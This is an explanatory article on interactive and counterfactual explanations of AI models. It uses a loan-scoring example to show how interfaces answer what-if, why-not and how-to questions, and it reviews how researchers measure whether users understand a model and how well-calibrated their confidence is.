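# Interactive explanations and simulations of AI behaviour: do they improve understanding, calibration and team performance?

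## What is an interactive explanation, and what is it meant to achieve?

An interactive explanation of an AI system is an explanation whose content depends on what the user changes, asks or selects. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application, the bank can send the applicant a fixed list of reasons, such as low income, a short credit history and two open debts. An interactive explanation would instead let her raise the income, lower the loan amount or close one of the debts in her application on a screen, and see after each change what the model would have decided.

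The list is a static explanation because its content is fixed in advance and the applicant can only read or browse it. Fold-out sections or a search box would not make it interactive, because the underlying text would stay the same whatever she did. On the screen, each altered application is a probe, meaning one input, question or simulated situation that a user gives a system to see how it behaves. A probe may also be a prompt for a language model or a room for a robot to drive through.

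A fixed list of reasons leaves obvious follow-up questions unanswered. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 design and user-experience practitioners at IBM about explanation in AI products. One complained that LIME, an algorithm that lists the features with the most influence on a single prediction, could give "boot cut" as the reason an item would not sell without showing whether a skinny cut would have made a difference.

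Explanations also differ in how much of the system they expose. A black-box explanation shows only inputs and outputs. A white-box explanation shows some of the inner workings, such as the points a credit model gives for income or the rule that triggered a rejection. (A "black-box model", by contrast, is a model too opaque for people to read directly.) Either kind of explanation can be static or interactive. The applicant's screen is interactive and black-box. If bars beside each field showed how the points changed as she typed, it would be interactive and white-box. If an experimenter adds the bars and the editable fields together, any gain could come from either.

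### The questions people ask

*Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (Lim and Dey, 2011) describes a prototype that uses location, movement, sound and calendar data to infer whether a phone's owner is free to talk. Users could ask it questions from a drop-down menu, and five of the question types apply directly to the loan.

| Question | Example for the loan | What the user supplies |
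|---|---|---|
| What | What did the model decide? | Nothing further |
| Why | Why did it reject my application? | Nothing further |
| Why not | Why did it reject me and not pass the case to a loan officer? | The outcome she expected |
| What if | What would it decide if I asked for 8,000 and not 12,000? | Changed inputs |
| How to | What would my application have to look like for approval? | The outcome she wants |

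The menu also covered the current inputs, the possible outputs, the system's certainty and the meaning of its terms. With a what-if question, the user names inputs and gets an output, while with a how-to question, the user names an output and gets inputs that would produce it. These question types don't specify how software computes the answers. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's yearly income had been 3,000 higher. It can answer a how-to question and often a why-not question. A bank could print such an explanation in a letter, so it need not be interactive.

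For their interviews, Liao and colleagues compiled a bank of questions in nine categories, starting with those that could be answered with existing algorithms. They added questions about training data, performance and the model's overall logic, and divided how-to questions into those about changes that would alter the output and those about changes that would not. Practitioners often ranked questions about why the model made a particular decision highest. What-if and how-to questions ranked low and made up only three of the 170 user questions in the interviews.

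That is weak evidence of low demand. The informants were designers reporting on users, all from one company, and few commercial products then offered what-if controls, so users had little occasion to ask. Some informants did think of uses when shown the category on a card. One imagined supply-chain managers adjusting a recommendation and seeing the effect on cost. Lim and Dey's participants had a what-if screen and used it unprompted. Two of them checked that family members would still see them as available in an emergency.

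### Fact and foil

A why-not question is contrastive, meaning that it asks why one thing happened rather than another. The philosopher Lipton called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. The idea reached AI research largely through *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of the social-science literature by Miller (not the Miller of the IBM interviews). Most writers the survey covers hold that every why-question has a foil, even when the speaker leaves it out. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, arguing that people also ask plain questions out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind, and turn to contrastive ones when something unexpected happens.

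One fact can have many foils (the alternatives it is contrasted with), as *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) stresses, and causes that explain it against one foil will not generally explain it against another. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since heat is a reason to do either. In Miller's toy classifier of arthropods, beetles have six legs and spiders eight, so the leg count is enough to explain why an image was labelled "beetle" rather than "spider". It doesn't explain why the label was "beetle" rather than "fly", because flies also have six legs and, in this model, differ from beetles only in their number of eyes.

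Lipton thought contrastive questions were easier to answer than plain ones, because the answer need only cite a difference rather than give the full causes. But whoever answers has to know the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind. People guess it from wording and tone. A classifier usually has no access to it, so Liao and colleagues see a case for interfaces in which users name the outcome they expected. The rejected applicant may be comparing herself with a neighbour whose loan was approved, or with her own successful application last year, and a static list shows her the same reasons in both cases.

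Researchers often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes contrastive explanations, which clarify the difference between two outcomes, from counterfactual explanations, which explore which small changes to the input would lead to a different outcome. The distinction blurs when there are only two possible outcomes. If a loan model can only approve or reject, any change that avoids rejection leads to approval. If the model can also refer a case to a loan officer, the smallest change that avoids rejection may lead to a referral, which does not answer an applicant who asked why she was not approved.

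### Where the idea comes from

Programs that answer "why" are about as old as expert systems, which reasoned from rules supplied by specialists. MYCIN, a 1970s program, advised physicians on infections. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's developers, its explanation facility began as a debugging aid when Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. The team then wrote a program to translate the rules into English so that physicians could read them, and Davis turned the command into WHY and added HOW.

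*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, a text that dates back to 1977) includes a consultation in which the program MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, lists three facts already established, and displays the rule that connects them to a conclusion. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN gives the higher-level goal, which is to identify the organism. The HOW command traces the reasoning back to show where an established fact came from. For one laboratory finding, MYCIN replies that the physician entered it at question 11. MYCIN could also answer a kind of why-not question by reporting what had kept it from using the rules that would have led to the other decision.

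MYCIN's explanations were unusually direct white-box explanations, because the rules it showed users were the rules it ran on, but they still disappointed people. MYCIN did not keep track of the dialogue, so users had to specify each question in full, and its developers found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew. It also did not store the medical reasons behind its rules, which was a serious gap when the user was a student.

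*Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) describes a similar tool for programmers, built for Alice, an environment for making interactive 3D worlds. Ko and Myers had watched programmers at work and found that 68% of their questions at the moment of failure were "why didn't" questions. They also found that half of all errors came from false assumptions programmers had made while debugging earlier errors. So the Whyline has a menu of "why did" and "why didn't" questions, generated from the program itself. In one session, a participant making a Pac-Man game saw that Pac did not shrink when the ghost touched him. She picked the question about this from the menu. The answer traced the events that had prevented the change and showed that Pac had already eaten the big dot, so there was no bug to fix.

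Ko and Myers report that in six matched debugging scenarios, participants with the Whyline needed about an eighth of the time that participants without it did. They also finished an average of 3.2 of six tasks, compared with 2.25 without it. This evidence is weak because the comparison is between five people in one study and four in an earlier one, and the researchers kept improving the tool between sessions. They also measured speed and tasks completed, not how well participants understood the program. A later version for Java needed a new interface, partly because the global menu of questions grew too quickly.

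Explorable explanations come from teaching and journalism. The designer Bret Victor popularised the term in 2011, though computer-based lessons with interactive examples go back to the 1960s. An explorable pairs a simulation of a concept with guidance, usually prose, that points out what to notice. Readers change a setting and compare what happens with what they expected. The person who writes an explorable can guide readers because they also wrote the simulation and know what it contains. Someone probing a credit model often has no such guide, and nobody may know which probes would be revealing.

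### Four goals

MYCIN's developers eventually listed five overlapping reasons for making a system explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Persuasion can conflict with understanding. Miller points out that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better at winning a user's trust than the true cause. Liao and colleagues found a milder form of this conflict at IBM, where product teams tended to worry that users trusted the AI too little and hoped explanations would raise adoption. An informant who worked on medical imaging instead talked about calibrating trust and telling users where the system was known to fail.

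Apart from persuasion, interactive explanations have four goals, which people often confuse with one another. The goals are clearest when a loan officer sees the model's recommendation before making the decision herself.

Understanding concerns a user's mental model, the picture of the system she uses to predict what it will do. Objective understanding is how well she predicts or explains the system's behaviour on a test with known answers. Researchers also use the term simulatability for how well an observer can predict a system's outputs, and counterfactual simulatability for how well the observer can predict them when the inputs are altered. Self-reported understanding is how well the user says she understands the system, and it can rise without her predictions improving.

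An officer's understanding is calibrated when her confidence in her predictions of the model's decisions matches how often they are right. If she predicts nine decisions in ten correctly but feels certain every time, she understands the model well and is still overconfident. A colleague who gets six in ten right and is 60% sure each time understands the model much less but knows this, and will be more inclined to check.

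Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong; overreliance means failing to override it when it is wrong. The gap is widest here, because a user can predict a model's output without knowing whether it is correct. The officer may be fully and justifiably confident that the model rejects nearly all self-employed applicants, but probing the model can't show her whether those applicants would have repaid. She can use her own knowledge of lending to judge that, and she may see from the pattern where to apply it.

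Team performance is the result that person and system reach together. It is complementary when it is better than what either achieves alone, and better reliance does not guarantee that. Suppose the model is right on 90 of 100 applications and the officer alone on 80. Without an explanation, she corrects 2 of the model's 10 errors and wrongly overrides 8 of its correct decisions, so the pair gets 84 right. With an explanation, she corrects 5 errors and wrongly overrides 6 correct decisions. Her reliance has improved on both counts, but the pair's 89 correct decisions are still one fewer than the model would have made alone. Probing also takes time, and one of the IBM informants reported that the doctors using the informant's product cared most about keeping their workflow uninterrupted.

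### Why interaction might help

One reason to expect a benefit is that people learn by doing. A user who has to choose what to test must first form some expectation, and a surprising result shows her where it went wrong. The Whyline uses this idea. When a programmer asks why something did not happen, the question reveals an assumption, which is sometimes wrong because the thing did happen. Miller also cites work by Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo in which trying to explain something improved people's understanding even when they failed to find the correct explanation. These are reasons to hypothesise that a slider on a credit model might have the same effect, but they don't show that it does.

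The other reason is that an interactive explanation can adapt to what each reader doesn't know. In conversation, people tailor explanations to what the listener already believes, and the listener's follow-up questions help them tailor it further. Nobody can write one text in advance that suits every reader, so an interface that responds to questions should waste less of the reader's attention on things she already knows. This hypothesis assumes that users can tell what they don't understand and pick a question that would clear it up.

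In a small study by Lim and Dey, that assumption held for some participants but not for others. In one scenario, a phone rang loudly in a library because the application had wrongly placed its owner in an office. One participant used the what-if screen to set the place to "library" and the ringer to "silent". She got the status she expected, so she could infer that the rules were sound and the sensing had gone wrong. Another participant, working on the same problem, forgot to change the place. Some asked how-to questions and compared long lists of conditions by hand, when a why-not question would have picked out the relevant condition. One man decided early that his friend must be busy, kept looking for clues that confirmed it, and needed the experimenter's help to find the real fault. Only twelve people went through the scenarios, and none of them used a static explanation, so the study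 doesn't show whether a fixed page would have helped them more.

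## How does an interface answer "what if", "why not" and "how to"?

Suppose a bank's model computes a score from two figures, an applicant's yearly income and her existing debt, both in thousands:

score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt

The bank approves every application with a score of 10 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 gets 20 − 12 = 8, so the bank refuses her. Since the software has the formula, it needs only arithmetic to answer her questions.

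She might ask what would happen if her income were 44. The software puts 44 into the formula, leaves her debt at 15 and gets 22 − 12 = 10, which is enough for approval. To answer a how-to question, the software works backwards from a score of 10 and solves for one input. This gives an income of 44 if her debt stays the same, or a debt of 12.5 if her income does.

When an applicant asks why the bank did not approve her, the foil (the outcome she is asking about) is approval. The software compares her score with the score needed for approval and finds that she is 2 points short. That number means little if she has never seen the formula, so the answer should also tell her how to close the gap. Each extra thousand of income adds 0.5 points and each thousand of debt repaid adds 0.8, so she needs 4 thousand more income or 2.5 thousand less debt. A useful why-not answer therefore overlaps heavily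 with the how-to answer.

### Answers from a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of tests in which each result determines the next test, and the last result determines the output. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a tree that first tests whether debt is above 14 and then tests income, giving four paths.

| Debt | Income | Output | How the applicant (income 40, debt 15) differs |
|---|---|---|---|
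| Above 14 | Below 50 | Refuse | She doesn't: this is her path |
| Above 14 | 50 or more | Approve | Her income is 10 too low |
| 14 or less | Below 35 | Refuse | Her debt is 1 too high, and her income is above the range |
| 14 or less | 35 or more | Approve | Her debt is 1 too high |

The software answers "why" by following her path from the top and reporting that her debt is above 14 and her income is below 50. It answers "why not" by collecting the paths that end in approval and comparing each one with hers. She fails only the income test on one path and only the debt test on the other, so either an income of 50 or a debt of 14 would have been enough. These two changes also answer "how to".

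The software has to compare whole paths because passing one test can lead to another. If her income had been 30, paying her debt down to 14 would have led to the test for an income of 35, which she would have failed, and the bank would still have refused her.

The software answers "what if" by running the altered application through the tree. An income of 44 was enough under the formula, but it doesn't change the tree's result because it is still below 50. If she tried only small increases, she might wrongly conclude that the model ignores income.

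Other systems need extra steps. If the applicant types her question in her own words, software must first translate it into one of these operations. If the question is about a robot or another agent that takes actions, the software may have to search recorded behaviour, because nobody can recreate the same situation.

### Many candidates for one "why not"

Under the formula, any mix of changes worth 2 points closes the gap, so there are infinitely many why-not answers. One is an income of 42 with a debt of 13.75. The small tree has only two paths to approval, but a larger tree could have hundreds, each giving a possible answer. An interface can't usefully show so many answers. Almost all methods for generating counterfactual explanations produce a single altered case, according to *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026).

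That case is usually meant to be the nearest one, but showing only the nearest hides other changes that would work. If the applicant sees only that she could bring her debt down to 14, she doesn't learn that an income of 50 would also have worked. This matters if her debt is a mortgage she can't repay early and she expects a promotion. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, point out that a single counterfactual may involve a fact the person can't change, even when she could have changed something else, so they recommend giving her several different ones.

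Which candidate is nearest also depends on how the features are scaled. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that the numerical scales of different features are rarely comparable in any meaningful way. Under the formula, reducing debt by 2.5 thousand is a smaller change than raising income by 4 thousand. But Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies between people. If that deviation is 10 thousand for income and 5 thousand for debt, the income change counts as 0.4 and the debt change as 0.5, so raising income is now nearer. Neither calculation accounts for how hard it would be for this applicant to earn more or repay her debt.

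The nearest answer also depends on how the software combines the changes. If it adds them up, the nearest answer under the formula changes only the debt. If it uses straight-line distance, which squares the changes first, the nearest answer changes both figures a little, to an income of about 41.12 and a debt of about 13.20. Squaring penalises one large change more than two small ones. Wachter and colleagues prefer the plain sum because it tends to produce explanations that change few features, and people find those easier to understand.

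Adams and Reinert (2025), in *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals*, use a different criterion. They model what a person already knows about the decisions and look for a counterfactual where that person's own predictions would be most uncertain, since an example there should teach the person more. The method depends on a good model of the person's knowledge, which a bank may not have for a new applicant. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds no single best method and no clear guidelines for choosing a counterfactual beyond checking that it is valid, meaning that the change alters the output. It proposes running several good methods and offering a varied set of their results.

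### Searching a model that nobody can read

A neural network with thousands of weights has no short formula to solve and no path to follow. Software can still look for an altered application that the network would approve. If x is the original application, x′ the altered one, f the model's score and d the distance between the two, the task is to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 10.

Wachter and colleagues turn the requirement and the distance into a single quantity to minimise:

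λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the score the applicant wants. The squared term penalises missing that score, and the distance term penalises changing too much. λ sets how heavily a miss counts.

The loan formula shows why λ has to grow during the search. Suppose the distance is the sum of the changes in thousands and the target y′ is 10. With λ at 1, the minimum is a debt of 13.28 and a score of 9.375, which is still a refusal, because getting closer to 10 would add more to the distance than it would take off the penalty for missing the target. With λ at 10 the score rises to about 9.94, and with λ at 100 to about 9.99. Wachter and colleagues keep increasing λ until the result is close enough. The score approaches 10 from below, so a careful bank would aim slightly higher and run the result through the model before showing it.

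Wachter and colleagues find each minimum with the same kind of optimiser that trains neural networks. The optimiser holds the network's weights fixed, rather than fitting them to data as in training, and adjusts the application using the network's gradient (how the score responds to a small change in each input). The bank needs access to the network to do this, although the applicant sees only inputs and outputs. The search can stop at a local minimum, where no small step improves the result although a better one exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore start it from several random points, keep the best result and suggest using the others as alternative counterfactuals.

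Most search methods are heuristics (*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, 2026). They return an altered case that changes the output, but usually don't prove that it is the closest such case to the original.

Even the nearest case can contain impossible values. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They then searched for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search returned a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Rescaling the features by their spread made the grade averages realistic, but they still had to restrict race.

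Researchers call the missing requirement plausibility. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) defines it as respecting the correlations between features in the observed data. A 22-year-old with 15 years of full-time employment fails that test, even though each figure is possible by itself. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a stricter requirement called connectedness. The altered case should lie near real cases with the desired outcome and be joined to them by a path that doesn't cross the decision boundary.

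A plausible change may still be useless to the applicant. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) defines actionability as suggesting only changes that a person can realistically make, and gives the example of someone who can reduce her debt but not her age. Software can enforce part of this by holding age fixed during the search. Changes that cause other changes are harder to handle. If the bank's model also used time in the current job, an applicant who reached an income of 44 by changing employers would reset her time in the job, so her new application would differ from the one the software had tested. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their method can change several features together, but it doesn't model how one affects another in the world.

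### Ranges instead of points

The nearest counterfactual only just meets the threshold for approval. If the applicant reduces her debt to 12.6 instead of 12.5, her score is 9.92 and the bank refuses her again. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that gives a range instead. In its example, the bank would approve the loan if the applicant's salary rose to any amount between 50,000 and 54,200.

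The method looks for the nearest point that remains a counterfactual however far the applicant misses it within a chosen margin. Suppose the margin is 1 thousand on both income and debt. For the loan formula, the steps are:

1. Find the nearest ordinary counterfactual, which is an income of 40 and a debt of 12.5 if distance is the sum of the changes.
2. Look for the worst miss within the margin. An income of 39 and a debt of 13.5 scores only 8.7.
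3. Search again for the nearest point, this time requiring that the same miss would still lead to approval. The result is an income of 40 and a debt of 10.875.
4. Check the worst miss from the new point. An income of 39 and a debt of 11.875 scores exactly 10, so the search ends.

The bank would approve any income from 39 to 41 combined with any debt from 9.875 to 11.875, but to reach the middle of these ranges the applicant has to repay 4.125 thousand instead of 2.5 thousand. A wider margin would give her more choice but require a larger change.

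For complicated models, the search may take many rounds of finding a miss and correcting for it. Maragno and colleagues prove that the search converges for trained decision trees, ensembles of trees and neural networks. Their ranges apply only to numerical features, and the method leaves categories such as occupation unchanged.

The bank would approve any application inside the ranges, but it would also approve some outside them, such as an income of 40 with a debt of 5 or 12. A reader could easily misread the ranges as the only acceptable values. People also may not learn the model's behaviour from ranges. In the experiment by Röber and colleagues, interval explanations improved estimates of house prices compared with no explanation, but not predictions of the model's output.

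### Exact reruns and approximations

An interface can answer a what-if question by running the model again on the changed input. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, built one in which users change the input and watch how the prediction would have changed. For the input tested, such an answer is exact, as long as the interface uses the same version of the model as the bank does. (A language model that picks its words partly at random needs repeated runs, because one run shows only one of its possible answers.)

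Other explanations approximate the model. A local surrogate is a simple model, often a straight line or a short list of weights, that approximates a complicated one near a single case. To build one, software makes many altered copies of the case, records the complicated model's output for each and fits the simple model to the results. LIME, the algorithm that the IBM practitioner complained about, works this way.

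For the loan formula, the surrogate would recover the true weights of 0.5 and −0.8. For the tree, the surrogate's weights depend on how widely the copies vary. If all the copies stay within half a thousand of the applicant's figures, the tree rejects every one and the surrogate gives both features a weight of zero. If income varies from 38 to 42 and debt from 12 to 18, only debt appears to matter. Income gets a weight only when some copies have incomes of at least 50 or below 35. Each surrogate accurately summarises the tree within its own range, but an applicant who doesn't know the range can't tell what the weights mean.

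Wachter and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong, even with a single input. They fitted straight lines around the same point on a curve, using ranges of different widths, and some lines sloped up while others sloped down. They then used the lines to look for an input that would give a score of −10. One line put it at −2.5, where the real score was 91.5. A counterfactual search on the curve itself gave 2.15, which met the target. They add that the two kinds of explanation answer different questions, and that a counterfactual would not help someone who wanted to know the local slope.

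Feature contributions can mislead even when the software computes them exactly. SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, takes the difference between a person's score and the average score and divides it among the person's features. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 10, and so a score of 17. SHAP attributes 5 points of our applicant's 9-point deficit to income and 4 to debt. She might conclude that she should work on income first, but each thousand of debt she repays would raise her score more than each extra thousand she earns. The contributions compare her with the average applicant and don't show what would get her approved.

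When a surrogate or a list of weights suggests a change, the software can run the model with that change before showing it to the user. This catches suggestions that don't work, but a successful check confirms the suggestion only for that one application and doesn't test the rest of the weights.

### What an answer reveals about untested inputs

If the model approves the applicant at an income of 44, she will probably assume that it would also approve her at 45. She'd be right under the formula, but the rerun doesn't show this. She is relying on a belief that more income never hurts an application.

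Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make the role of such beliefs precise. They start with all the models a person considers possible that agree with the output she has seen, then remove those that would not have given the same explanation. An explanation is informative if the remaining models are less flexible as a group, meaning less able to fit random labels. If she assumes only that the score changes smoothly, a counterfactual that is merely some application with the other outcome is not informative, because the remaining models can still fit any finite set of other applications just as well. More explanations of the same kind don't help. The same reasoning applies to a rerun, which also gives her the output for one more point.

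Explanations that cover a whole region do better. In the table, "nearest" refers to straight-line distance in thousands.

| Answer | Example | What follows for untested applications |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Approval at income 44, debt 15 | Nothing without further assumptions |
| Full path in the tree | Refusal when debt is above 14 and income below 50 | The tree refuses every application on that path |
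| Counterfactual proven to be the nearest | Approval at about income 41.12, debt 13.20, which is 2.12 away | The model refuses every application closer to hers than 2.12 |
| Counterfactual from a heuristic search | Approval at income 44, debt 15, which is 4 away | Nothing about applications in between: a debt of 12.5 is closer and also gets approval |
| Interval counterfactual | Approval for income 39 to 41 with debt 9.875 to 11.875 | The model approves everything inside both ranges; applications outside remain open |
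| Surrogate or feature weights | Weights of 0.5 and −0.8 | Nothing certain unless the model is known to be simple or the weights stable nearby |

Most software searches for counterfactuals with heuristics that don't guarantee finding the nearest one. Günther and colleagues write that this is true of all practical methods, which is too sweeping, because Maragno and colleagues solve their version of the search to proven optimality for several kinds of model.

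Their negative results also concern what an explanation can guarantee, and a bank's model may be much more predictable than the worst case they allow for. With the right background knowledge, an applicant can learn a lot from a few reruns. If she knows that the score is a weighted sum of income and debt plus a constant, and the screen shows scores as well as decisions, she can work out the whole formula from three reruns. Her own figures score 8, and changing only her income to 44 or only her debt to 12.5 gives a score of 10. The bank could also tell her that a change of one thousand in either figure never moves the score by more than 0.8. She could then work out from her score of 8 that no combination of changes adding up to less than 2.5 thousand would get her approved.

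An explanation that leaves a feature unchanged doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant. In the law-school example, Wachter and colleagues found counterfactuals that changed the race of black students but none that changed the race of white students, although the same network scored both groups. A white student reading only their own explanation would therefore have seen no evidence that the prediction depended on race.

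All these inferences also depend on the bank keeping the same model. A wide range protects the applicant if she misses a target, but Maragno and colleagues show that it may not protect her if the bank retrains the model. If the new formula subtracts 1.0 × debt instead of 0.8 × debt, an income of 40 and a debt of 10.875 score 9.125, and the bank refuses her even though those figures are in the middle of the range it gave her. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a bank could promise by contract to approve an applicant who meets the stated terms within a set period.

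## How can one measure whether people understand a system, and whether they know how well they do?

To find out what a loan applicant has inferred from a model's answers, a researcher has to show her new applications, ask her to predict the model's outputs, and compare her predictions with the real ones. The table lists five such tests for the loan formula used earlier (score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt, both in thousands, with loans approved at a score of 10 or above).

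| Test | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an output | An applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 20. What does the model decide? | Refusal (score 9) |
| Predict the effect of a change | The model refused her. What would it decide if her debt were 18? | Approval (score 10.6) |
| Fill in a missing input | The model approved a man with a debt of 20. Was his income 45, 50 or 55? | 55 (score 11.5; the others give 6.5 and 9) |
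| State the rule | How does the model decide? | Each thousand of debt counts 1.6 times as much as a thousand of income, and a fixed score is enough for approval |
| Find a fault | Which good customers does the model refuse? | For instance, people with low incomes and large savings, because savings are not in the formula |

In forward simulation, participants predict a model's output. Researchers use "counterfactual simulation" for two different tasks. In one, shown in the table, the researcher changes the application and asks the participant what the model would then decide. In the other, the participant changes the application herself to try to reverse the decision. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses the second task. A participant can pass it with an extreme change, such as cutting the debt to zero, without knowing where the threshold lies, so the size of her change matters too.

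Someone may predict a system's behaviour well without being able to state the rule it follows, or may state the rule but misapply it. When people write the rule in their own words, graders must also agree on which answers are correct. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, avoid this grading problem by using multiple-choice questions about how a model of bicycle rentals treats particular ranges of its inputs.

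A fault-finding test needs a known fault. Kruschel and colleagues created one by training their model on too little data, which raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130. They then trained a second model on all the data and treated the ranges where the two models differed most as faults. Participants had to pick the faulty range from six options. To pass, they had to judge where the model's output was implausible, not just describe the model accurately.

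### Keeping prior knowledge out

Someone who has never seen the bank's model can guess that high incomes help and debts hurt. If such guesses are right on 75% of the test questions, a score of 80% after an hour with the interface shows very little learning.

A researcher can remove the advantage of prior knowledge by hiding what the attributes mean. For example, income and debt can be labelled "attribute A" and "attribute B", or participants can classify invented creatures by invented traits. Anything participants know about the model must then come from the experiment. However, they also can't use knowledge that would normally help them choose probes and notice odd results, so the test may give a wrong estimate of how well a loan officer would learn about a loan model.

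Another solution is to keep the names and test people on cases where common sense gives the wrong answer. The weak bicycle model predicted higher demand in strong wind, so participants who relied on their own idea of cycling weather would get that case wrong.

Researchers also have to choose the test cases carefully. If a model is right 80% of the time, a participant who knows the subject can predict its output 80% of the time by giving the true answer and ignoring the model. Using equal numbers of cases that the model gets right and wrong lowers this strategy's score to 50%. But it also makes the model's errors more common than in ordinary use, so the scores don't show how often people would predict the model correctly at work.

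### Testing before and after an explanation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, developed a two-phase design that later experiments have adapted. In three earlier experiments, participants had predicted the output for the same cases whose explanations they were reading. That can give the answer away, since a LIME explanation may include the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal separated the explained cases from the test cases:

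1. The participant studies 16 cases with their true labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. She predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases without looking back.
3. She studies the original 16 cases again, now with explanations.
4. She predicts the output for the same new cases again.

The result is the change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4. In the counterfactual version, the participant sees a case, its true label, the model's output and an altered copy of the case. She predicts the output for the copy, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Half the alterations change the output, so she cannot do well by always answering "no change".

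Hase and Bansal balanced the cases between those the model got right and those it got wrong, and they required participants to make a prediction for every case. If participants could skip cases, an explanation that applied to only a few might look excellent on those few.

They write that any improvement in the second phase can only come from the explanations. That is too strong, because participants also saw the examples and answered the same questions a second time. None of their ten groups repeated the test without explanations, so the design can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of practice.

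The experiment was also small, with 32 students completing 39 tests of five explanation methods. LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 20. A combination of four methods raised accuracy on film reviews by about 4 points, but the interval ran from −7 to 15, so the true effect could be harmful or a large benefit.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, use the two phases for a language model's answers to yes/no questions. Before participants saw any explanation, they predicted between 36% and 82% of the answers correctly, depending on how the researchers had altered the questions, so the choice of alterations affects how much an explanation can improve predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also uses predictions on altered inputs, to compare two kinds of explanation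 of a language model.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 2024) put people with and without explanations in separate groups, which removes the practice problem. Participants predicted which bird species an AI would name for four new photographs. However, the explanations appeared with the test photographs, and some consisted of pictures of similar birds from the training data, usually of the species the AI had chosen. A participant could score well by recognising the species in those pictures, without learning anything that would help with the next photograph.

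### Confidence and calibration

To measure calibration, the researcher also asks participants how likely each of their predictions is to be correct. On a question with two possible answers, the scale runs from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. A participant who gets 12 of 20 predictions right (60%) with a mean confidence of 80% is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

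The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, penalises each prediction separately:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

The score for each prediction is the squared difference between the participant's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If she says 80% every time, each right prediction scores 0.2² = 0.04 and each wrong one 0.8² = 0.64, which averages to 0.28 if 60% of her predictions are right. She would have scored better, at 0.25, by claiming to know nothing and saying 50% every time.

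All four people in the next table get 12 of 20 predictions right.

| Participant | Stated confidence | Overconfidence | Confidence when right minus when wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% every time | 20 points | 0 | 0.28 |
| Ben | 60% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Carla | 100% on 4 predictions, all right; 50% on 16, of which 8 are right | 0 | +17 points | 0.20 |
| Dan | 50% on his 12 right predictions, 75% on his 8 wrong ones | 0 | −25 points | 0.375 |

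Ben, Carla and Dan each have a mean confidence of 60%, which matches their accuracy, so the average doesn't reveal a problem with any of them. But Ben can't tell which of his predictions to check. Carla knows she can act on four of hers, while Dan is most confident when he is wrong.

The Brier score can be split to show where the differences come from. Group a person's predictions by stated confidence, and let q be her overall accuracy. Then

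Brier score = calibration error + q(1 − q) − separation

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Separation is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and q. With q at 0.6, the middle term is 0.24 for all four people. Anna's calibration error adds 0.04 to this, and Carla's separation subtracts 0.04. Dan's separation is high, at 0.24, because his confidence distinguishes his right predictions from his wrong ones, but he is more confident when he is wrong. This shows in his calibration error of 0.375 and in the negative difference in the table.

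Many experiments record confidence on a scale of 1 to 5, which cannot be compared directly with percentage accuracy. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised mean confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 and accuracy by two percentage points, from 61.4%. Confidence clearly grew more than accuracy, but a rating of 4.38 doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage, so nobody can say how overconfident the participants were.

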